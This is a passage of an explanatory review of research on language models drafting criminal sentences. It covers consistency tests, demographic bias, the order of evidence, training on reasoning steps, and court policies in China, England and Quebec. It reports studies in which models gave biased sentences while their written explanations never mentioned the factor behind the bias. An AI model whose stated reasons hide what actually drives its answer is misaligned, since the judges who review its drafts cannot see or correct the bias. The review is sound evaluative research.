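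Agreement between models matters because courts might not all use the same one, but it doesn't confirm that a sentence is right, since models learn from much of the same text. A strong correlation also leaves room for large errors. In a sample that includes both minor and very serious crimes, a model can rank the cases well and still miss many of the prison terms by a year.

People sentence inconsistently, so their consistency is a low standard for comparison. The University of Cambridge describes research by a PhD student, Uhl, in which all the participants sentenced the same thief. A suspended prison sentence was chosen by 54% of them, community service by 30%, immediate prison by 9% and a fine by 5%. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

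### One stolen phone in Poland

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, also studied theft, but with models as the judges. They wrote indictments in Polish for the theft of a smartphone from a shopping mall. In each, security staff stopped the defendant about 50 metres from the shop and recovered the phone undamaged, and the defendant later confessed. The researchers changed the defendant's gender, birthplace or education in separate experiments, with 50 to 100 indictments for each group. In a one-line prompt, they asked the models for a verdict based on the case file.

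These are the average prison terms in months from the gender experiment:

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.58 | 8.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 | 6.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 | 4.97 |

Mixtral's sentences varied the most. For the same crime, it gave men a median of 6 months, with sentences ranging from 0 to 40 months. Struniawski and colleagues conclude that models do not give stable sentences for identical cases.

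Several differences between the studies could explain why this result looks so unlike the Haifa ones:

- **Model.** The Polish study used small or medium-sized open models, and Mixtral, the least stable, dates from 2023. GPT, Gemini and Claude are probably better at following instructions and at judging how serious a crime is.
- **Prompt.** The Polish prompt didn't specify a format, so a model could impose a fine, a suspended term or immediate prison. Some of the zeros may just be other kinds of punishment. The researchers also used Mixtral to extract the numbers from the answers and corrected some by hand, which could have added errors.
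- **Law.** The prompt added no sentencing rules. Quoting the statute probably wouldn't have helped much, because Polish law allows three months to five years for theft. A 40-month sentence is lawful, however odd it looks for a phone that the shop got back.
- **Measure.** The Haifa researchers compared the models' spread with the judges'. Struniawski and colleagues looked at the models' spread on its own, and a range from 0 to 40 depends on the two most extreme answers.

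The answer may depend most on how consistency is measured. The middle half of Mixtral's sentences for men lay between 6 and 12 months. Uhl's participants disagreed about whether the thief in their case should go to prison at all, so Mixtral might have looked consistent compared with them.

High variation also makes differences between groups hard to interpret. Mixtral gave men 2.28 months more than women on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.098). Gemma's results by birthplace are stronger evidence of unequal treatment. It gave women born in Warsaw 4.49 months and women born in the Middle East or Africa 2.38 months (p = 0.006). Struniawski and colleagues suggest that these disparities match those in real courts. But the research they cite on ethnicity found harsher sentences for Black and Hispanic defendants, whereas Gemma gave defendants born abroad lighter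 sentences.

The paper's birthplace results for Mixtral are best ignored. They match Llama's to within 0.01 months in every group, which suggests a copying error.

### Turning the randomness off

The same team changed the set-up in a follow-up study, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025). They set the models' randomness to zero and quoted the theft statute in every indictment. They tested Mixtral and Llama 2 70B, and varied the defendant's gender, the number of children and the value of the stolen item.

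With randomness set to zero, a model should give the same sentence each time it sees the same case, but these models still sentenced similar cases differently. The researchers found significant differences between groups, especially in how the models treated women with children.

The study can't show whether quoting the statute helped, because every indictment included it. It also treats the value of the stolen item as legally irrelevant, which is hard to accept. Stealing a more valuable item does more harm, so it may deserve a harsher sentence.

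Lowering a model's randomness can make it more sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that repeating a prompt and rewording it test different kinds of stability, and that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

An invented example shows how this could happen in sentencing. With one wording of the facts, a model has a 55% chance of giving 6 months and a 45% chance of giving 8. With another wording, the chances are reversed. At normal randomness, the change in wording raises the average sentence only slightly, from 6.9 to 7.1 months. At zero randomness, the model always picks the likelier answer, so it gives 6 months with the first wording and 8 with the second. Repeated runs with the same wording would then give the same sentence, but the change in wording would add two months.

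A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of contracts, models answered 30 questions 12 times each under slightly different conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 25 of the questions the same way all 12 times, but four of those answers were wrong. Averaging nine independent runs reduces the variation to a third of that of a single run, but the average will still be wrong if the model misreads a threshold every time.

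### Changing a decisive fact

A consistent model should also change its sentence when a legally important fact changes. The *JPO* team tested this on 500 cases. People with legal training edited one fact in each case that should alter the outcome, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The team then counted how often the model's article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires:

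| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 43% |
| After learning the rationales | 61% |
| Full JPO | 83% |
| Full JPO, with rationales written from the answer backwards | 60% |

This is the clearest evidence that training on reasoning steps can make sentences vary for the right reasons. The last row differs from full JPO only in how the teacher model wrote its rationales. When the teacher wrote them backwards from the answer, the complete method did no better than the first training stage had done with forward rationales. The model's ordinary sentence score fell much less, so an accuracy test alone would have shown little of the problem.

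The test is lenient in one respect, because it checks the direction of a change but not its size. For example, Article 234 of China's Criminal Law allows up to three years for a minor injury and sets three to ten years for many serious ones. If an edit changed a minor injury to a serious one and the model raised its sentence from 10 months to 14, that would count as a success, even though the new sentence would be far below the three-year minimum.

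A case also counts if only the article or the charge changes. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because many of these edits should affect neither. For example, when an edit makes an injury worse, the charge is still intentional injury under Article 234, so the term has to change.

Some of the successes may be luck. If a model's sentences vary from run to run, an edited case will often get a different sentence by chance, and about half of those changes will be in the right direction. This could account for much of the untrained model's 43%. Running the unedited cases twice would show how much of the change was random.

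The JPO paper interprets the results as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The results show that the answer depends more on the facts after training, but this could happen without the answer depending on the reasoning. A simple text classifier, which writes no reasoning, can also change its answer when "minor injury" becomes "serious injury". A more direct test would keep the facts the same, change one step of the reasoning, such as the sentencing range, and check whether the sentence changes to match.

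Even the full method failed in 85 of the 500 cases (17%). The people who edited the cases chose facts that should change the outcome, so the edits weren't subtle.

### Changing an irrelevant fact

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test by changing facts that shouldn't affect the sentence. They started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and a list of 65 attributes. Some attributes describe the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education and the judge's age. Others describe the crime or the procedure, such as when the crime took place or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

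For each judgment, the researchers replaced only the text that mentioned an attribute, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They excluded some crimes where an attribute is legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models then sentenced the defendants, with instructions not to explain their answers.

#### Inconsistency and bias

Hu and colleagues measured inconsistency as the share of judgments in which the model's answer changed when one attribute of the case was changed. The overall score is the average of these shares across attributes, with weights based on the number of cases. For example, if changing the defendant's sex altered 20% of 1,000 sentences and changing the court's level altered 8% of 500, the overall inconsistency, using case counts as weights, would be 240 ÷ 1,500, or 16%.

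Bias means that the changes tend to go in one direction. The researchers measured it with a regression that compares versions of the same case. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the sentence in months. A coefficient of 0.05 for an attribute means that the attribute lengthens sentences by about 5%, for example from 36 months to roughly 38.

They also checked whether a model was less accurate for some groups than for others, which is different from bias. In the paper's invented example, a court gives a man and a woman 150 months each, and the model predicts 100 for the man and 200 for the woman. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for both.

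All three problems were widespread across the 16 models. Bias was strongest for demographic attributes. A model's size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference, but changing the randomness setting affected fairness.

#### Why steadier models could be more biased

Models that changed their sentences more often tended to be less biased. This seems odd, but it can happen because random changes cancel out. Suppose two models sentence 100 defendants, first as men and then as women:

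| | Sentences that rise by 2 months | Sentences that fall by 2 months | Inconsistency | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 months |
| Model B | 15 | 0 | 15% | +0.3 months |

Model A is four times as inconsistent as model B, but only model B is biased against women. Model A is still unfair, because thirty of the defendants it sentences would get two extra months for no legal reason, even though the average sentence for women wouldn't change.

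Part of the pattern may also be a statistical artifact. Random variation makes a regression less precise, so the same bias is harder to detect in an inconsistent model than in a consistent one. The relationship is also tentative because it is based on only 16 models.

The inconsistency measure has a similar weakness to JPO's edited-fact test. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some changes may have nothing to do with the edited attribute. The measure also counts a one-month change the same as a five-year change.

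Hu and colleagues also found that models that predicted the courts' real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. This may be because models learn patterns from past judgments that aren't legal rules. For example, higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model might learn to give longer sentences just because a higher court is hearing the case. Training on past sentences, as JPO and MSR² do, could strengthen such patterns.

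Written explanations may not reveal the bias. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing answers from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation. A judge reading one of these drafts would have seen no sign of the bias, which appears only when someone changes the defendant's sexual orientation and compares the sentences.

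In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) found that prestige from a person's credentials influenced models much less than it influenced people. Overall, the models did modestly better than the human benchmarks, but Liu concluded that their answers varied too much for use in court at present.

### The order of the evidence

The order in which a model reads the evidence shouldn't matter either. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and another that suggested innocence. The models read the two parts in one order or the other, then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10.

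In half of the trials, the models also had to give a rating after the first part. Each model had 720 trials per prompt, with 30 for each combination of case, order and rating procedure.

An earlier experiment with the same cases found that people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-4o's ratings also clearly depended on the order of the evidence, and GPT-5.2's depended on it less. The extra rating also affected GPT-4o's final answer, but not in the same way as it affected people's.

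Bessis and colleagues then tried to remove these effects with prompts that emphasised legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification. The prompts had limited and inconsistent effects on both models and didn't reliably remove the influence of order.

The study measured guilt ratings, but a model that drafts a sentence usually starts from facts that a court has already established. The order of those facts could still affect the sentence, for example if one version ends with a confession and another with the victim's injuries. The effect on a prison term may not be as large as the effect on a guilt rating.

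Like the extra rating, a reasoning chain that makes a model choose a sentencing range or starting point before the final term requires an intermediate judgment. That step may prevent legal mistakes, but it could also push the final answer in a way the facts don't justify. Bessis and colleagues tested an intermediate rating of guilt after half the evidence, so a starting point chosen after reading all the facts might be less of a problem.

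Prompts can also fail to make a model take something into account. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o disregarded how sympathetic the defendant was when it decided an appeal in a war crimes case. It did so even when the researchers added instructions, at two places in the prompt, to consider sympathy for the defendant, which they described as something real judges often do. Ignoring sympathy may be a virtue when deciding an appeal on a point of law, but sentencing rules give weight to some personal facts, such as remorse, and a model needs to respond to those.

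### With and without the law

Few of these studies changed the statutes or reasoning instructions given to the model and measured the effect. The others measured how much a model's answers vary, which helps in deciding whether to trust the model but can't show what makes its answers more consistent.

| Study | Change in law or reasoning | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon | Three prompts, one with step-by-step reasoning | Spread of sentences and distance from the judges' average |
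| Gazal-Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph | None in the main comparisons | Agreement between runs, models and courts |
| Struniawski and colleagues, first study | None | Spread of sentences and differences between groups |
| Struniawski and colleagues, second study | None, since every prompt quoted the statute | Differences between groups |
| *JPO* | Training on reasoning steps | Response to a decisive fact |
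| Hu and colleagues | None in the main comparisons | Response to irrelevant facts |
| Bessis and colleagues | Prompts for expertise, deliberation or justification | Effect of order on guilt ratings |
| *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* | General legal principles in some prompts | Difference in sentences by sexual orientation |

The study of sexual orientation comes closest to testing the effect of supplying the law. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap between heterosexual and LGBTQ defendants but didn't remove it. However, general principles are less specific than a statute with a sentencing range, and a smaller gap between two groups doesn't mean repeated sentences vary less.

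The closest evidence on whether reasoning prompts make repeated runs more consistent comes from outside sentencing. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models grade other models' output five times with each of three prompts: a basic one, one with detailed criteria and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every combination of model and prompt, and differed by no more than 0.37% between prompt types. But the researchers set the models' randomness to zero, which left little variation for a prompt to reduce. A prison term also has many more possible values than most grades.

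The effect of supplying the law probably depends on why the sentences vary. In Deng's fraud case, a model might treat RMB 50,000 as "large" in half of its runs and give 24 months, and treat it as "huge" in the other half and give 42, for a standard deviation of 9 months. Article 266 alone wouldn't settle which category applies, but the Hunan rules would, so every run should then start from the same sentencing range.

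Neither source would remove variation within the range, and much of the variation in the Polish phone case was of that kind.

A reasoning chain could make sentences more or less consistent. Making the model choose a starting point before it adjusts the sentence might lead to more similar results across runs. But a longer answer also creates more chances for the runs to diverge, for instance if the model counts a confession as a mitigating factor in one run and overlooks it in another.

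Researchers could test this by giving a model 100 cases, 20 times in each of four versions: with neither aid, with the law, with the reasoning steps, and with both. For each case and version, they would calculate the standard deviation of the 20 sentences and the share within the legal range. At *JPO*'s estimate of $9.70 per 1,000 cases for GPT-5.2, the 8,000 answers would cost about $80, or somewhat more with the text of the law in the prompts.

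## Is matching past sentences the right goal, and what do courts allow?

Nearly every benchmark for this task treats the sentence one court gave as the right answer. Another judge might have decided differently on the same facts, so a model can lose points without making a legal mistake. Past sentences are still useful evidence of how courts punish a crime, but a model that matched every one exactly would also reproduce the differences between judges.

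Courts give AI a more limited role than the benchmarks do. As of late 2026, official policy in China and Quebec leaves the decision to the judge, and England's plans for AI in the Crown Court cover research and case preparation.

### Two thefts with the same facts

Suppose two people in the same province each steal a laptop worth RMB 6,000 and confess. One judge gives six months and another gives ten. If a model treats the defendants alike and proposes the same term for both, any term from six to ten months will be off by an average of two months, and any other term will be off by more. To match both sentences, the model would have to give the defendants different terms based on something legally irrelevant, such as the name of the court.

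For these two defendants, a better score means less equal treatment. This may be partly why Hu and colleagues found more bias in the models that predicted real sentences more accurately.

Real cases are rarely this simple, and some regional differences are lawful. A model should apply Hunan's fraud threshold in Hunan, but it shouldn't copy a local habit of harsh sentencing that no rule supports, even though the usual scores reward both equally.

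Changes in the law cause a similar problem. Every sentence in CAIL2018 predates the 2021 national sentencing guidelines, so a model could lose points for correctly applying the current rules.

The GLARE team left out prison terms as too subjective. The Haifa team compared models with the average of many judges, which removes the effect of which judge hears a case but keeps any mistake the judges share. JPO goes further by rewarding sentences close to the average for a whole charge. A better test would have several judges sentence the same cases independently. Researchers could then see whether a model's term falls within the judges' range, and how much of its error comes from disagreement among the judges.

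### Equal treatment and mercy

The argument for consistency is that one laptop thief shouldn't spend four more months in prison than another because a different judge heard the case. Stable rules also protect defendants from prejudice and whim, since it is easier to appeal against a departure from a known standard than against a judge's general impression.

Discretion can also defeat the purpose of a law. *Judge AI* discusses a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. The study found that a statistical model could cut the share of defendants in jail by 41.9% without increasing crime. Bail is an easier case for a program than sentencing, though, because researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, while no later event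 shows whether eight months was the right sentence for a theft.

The argument for individual judgment is that nobody can write down every relevant combination of factors in advance, and that mercy depends on the whole situation. Suppose one of the laptop thieves stole to pay for his daughter's operation after a hospital had turned her away. Guidelines could include a percentage adjustment for family hardship, but how much the hardship excuses depends on other facts, such as whether he had asked anyone for help and whether his victim was poor too.

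Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that mechanical consistency can undermine substantive justice. Their evidence on sentencing is weak, because the error rates they list for "sentencing recommendations" come from tests of legal research tools. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue more precisely that using a language model to find the ordinary meaning of a legal term doesn't make the choice objective, because applying the term always involves a value judgment. The same applies to "serious circumstances" in China's drug law. If a court uses a model to decide what is serious, part of the judge's discretion passes to whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt.

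Tailoring sentences to individuals is more compatible with equal treatment than it seems. If a sick child is a good reason to spare one thief, it is a good reason to spare the next thief in the same position, and a judge who states the reason lets other courts follow it. Judges can consider many factors and still treat people equally, provided they act on reasons they would apply again, since mercy without such a reason is hard to tell apart from favouritism.

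There is also a more practical problem. A judge can ask the defendant why he did it, but a language model works from a written summary that may not mention the hospital's refusal.

### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* shows how hard it is to say which kind of judging is better. In it, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal concerns a conviction, not a sentence, so the experiment bears on sentencing only indirectly.

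The defendant was a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **Precedent.** One version of the file included an earlier ruling that specific direction wasn't necessary, which supported the conviction. The other included a ruling that it was, which supported a reversal.
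- **Sympathy.** In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows how much more or less often it upheld the conviction than the two human groups did, in percentage points:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Compared with judges | Compared with students |
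|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | +60 | +9 |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | −4 | +4 |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | −3 | +20 |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | −16 | +11 |

GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most over the sympathetic defendant whose conviction the precedent supported. GPT-4o upheld his conviction all 25 times, but only 40% of the judges did. Their other differences weren't statistically significant. There were only 31 judges, or about eight for each of the four combinations. Oddly, they upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent supported reversal than when it supported conviction.

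#### Better judge or good student?

According to Posner and Saran, many readers concluded that GPT-4o was the better judge. It followed the precedent and ignored a legally irrelevant fact. Its rulings always matched its reasons, whereas three of the 31 judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then reversed it. But the judges had only an hour, so they probably err less often in real cases.

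Posner and Saran reject the reading that GPT-4o was better than the judges. They argue that because GPT-4o decided much as the students did, this would mean the students were also better than the judges, which few people would accept. They also see value in judges' willingness to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. But they concede that there is no objective standard for deciding who judged better.

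The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because judges can be better than students overall and still be wrong to let sympathy affect a question about the elements of a crime.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. This weakens the defence of individual judgment, because nobody can review a reason that a judge doesn't state. It is also a problem for training on past judgments, because a model could learn that some kinds of defendants get lighter treatment from judgments that contain no reason for the difference and no limit on it.

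#### Newer models

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six newer models, each at two randomness settings. In three of the 12 set-ups, the model treated the sympathetic defendant more leniently, as the judges had. In another, it treated him more harshly. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, didn't respond to sympathy at either setting.

They suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle signs of sympathy because it worked from summaries. But they say they summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. GPT-4o received the agreed facts and the briefs in full, and these contained the details about the defendant's character. The differences between models may therefore have more to do with training than with how much text a model can read.

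### Chinese courts

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) set the national policy. AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. Judges may treat its output only as a reference, and they may refuse to use it. Within these limits, the Court encourages tools that find laws and similar cases, help to draft and review documents, and warn of deviations from the usual standards. The policy doesn't mention sentencing, but an unusually long prison term is an obvious candidate for such a warning.

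The Court has kept to this position. In March 2026 its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

Shenzhen has gone furthest in using the technology. According to China Daily (2025), the city introduced a system in 2023 for filing, document review, hearings and drafting, which cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the city's judges processed 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and that dozens more cities will introduce the system. Those figures come from the Shenzhen court and measure output, not the quality of judgments. According to Zhang and Xu, the system covers almost all civil and commercial cases, which leaves its role in criminal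 sentencing unclear.

A Shenzhen guide from May 2026 would rule out most of the systems in the sentencing experiments, at least as tools for proposing a prison term. Meng and Liu (2026) wrote the guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, for a research group that included the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court. It is advice for courts and developers, not legislation, and covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Under the guide, developers must block "judgment suggestions" and one-click conclusions, and a judge must confirm every key decision before the agent continues. The guide also warns against asking an agent for a whole judgment while skipping the fact-finding and legal reasoning that should lead to it. Any law the agent relies on must come from a certified database, which amounts to a strict form of statute injection.

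The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* reports that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings. It lists a Chinese sentencing prediction system called Xiao Baogong, but the listing doesn't show how often judges use the system or how much weight they give it.

Shanghai's courts are moving from using software to check cases to using it to help handle them. In *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, the Shanghai High People's Court invites bids for software that extracts the key elements of a case and lets the judge edit them. A rule-based sentencing program would also need a judge to check those elements.

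The Chinese approach involves some tension. A system that warns a judge that 30 months is unusually long must use some estimate of the usual term, so the warning works much like a suggestion, though it at least comes after the judge has chosen a term.

### England and Quebec

UK ministers announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, in a press release from 9 June 2026, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. The assistants will help with legal research and case analysis, and developers must first test them in controlled environments. Judges also plan to use a separate tool to find cases that are ready for trial. Sentencing isn't among the planned uses. Scottish Legal News' report on the plans, *England*, adds that the Ministry of Justice ruled out any role for AI in judicial decisions.

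Quebec's courts have gone into more detail. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* are joint guidelines that the heads of the province's courts signed on 31 August 2026. The courts call them recommendations, but write in one passage that judges "must not" use AI to determine an outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons for a decision. They also advise against using it for legal reasoning or weighing relevant factors. The guidelines don't name sentencing, but drafting a criminal sentence involves nearly all of these tasks, even when the model is given the statute or a reasoning chain.

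Judges in Quebec may use AI to correct or translate text they have written, as long as it isn't a draft judgment. They may also use it to put facts they have already identified in chronological order, to summarise a document without interpreting it, or to find information in a particular source. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports a lawyer's complaint that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining proper use. The complaint is only partly fair, because the permitted uses come with conditions and a checklist, but those uses are narrow.

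Quebec's courts had recently been more open to AI drafting. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, describes a trial in which about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for decisions. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) says that these citations raised the possibility that AI had been used and made the need for rules seem more urgent.

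In April, the Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's decision for a similar reason. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that the precedents cited in the decision didn't exist. According to Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, the court also objected that AI's rigid programmed logic is incompatible with discretion. That objection applies better to a rule-based program than to a language model, whose sentences for nearly identical cases can vary widely.

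### What a judge can check

A draft that quotes its statute and lists its reasoning steps gives the judge specific claims to check. In Deng's case, a judge could compare the quoted article with the official text, look up the Hunan threshold and confirm that the term is within the range. If the draft mentions a confession, the judge can look for it in the file. If the draft gave only "36 months", the judge would have to redo the whole analysis to find a mistake.

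Omissions are harder to spot, because a draft that leaves out an earlier prison term can look as complete as a correct one. The steps also don't help much with choosing a starting point, because there may be no text that explains why it should be 42 months and not 50.

Nobody seems to have tested whether judges catch these errors. The closest evidence is from the *JPO* study, where legal experts rejected some of the sentencing steps they reviewed. This shows that lawyers will find fault with a draft when their task is to grade it. But they weren't deciding real cases under time pressure, and the study didn't measure how many errors they missed. Zhang and Xu argue that people must already know the right answer to notice a model's mistakes, but they don't test this. A written argument could make matters worse if it persuades a judge to accept an incorrect sentence.

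The false citations in Quebec show that serious errors can reach a published decision, even when a simple search would expose them. They can't show how often this happens, because errors that judges catch in drafts aren't reported.

Workload probably matters too. If Shenzhen's judges worked the same hours in 2025 as in 2024, handling 50% more cases left them a third less time for each. That is fine if the system saved them typing, but it is a problem if they spent less time reading each file.

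The checklist that accompanies Quebec's guidelines addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It includes a question about whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This precaution is sensible, but it removes much of the benefit of a draft. The Superior Court of Quebec and the other courts acknowledge that verification can take as much time as the tool saves.

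A program could instead check the judge's work after the judge has chosen a term and written the reasons. It would compare the term with the statutory range and point out any sentencing factor in the file that the reasons leave out. It might also catch contradictions like those of the three judges in the war crimes experiment. China's policy already encourages tools that review documents. Quebec's judges couldn't use such a program without going against current guidelines, which advise them not to give draft judgments to an AI tool.
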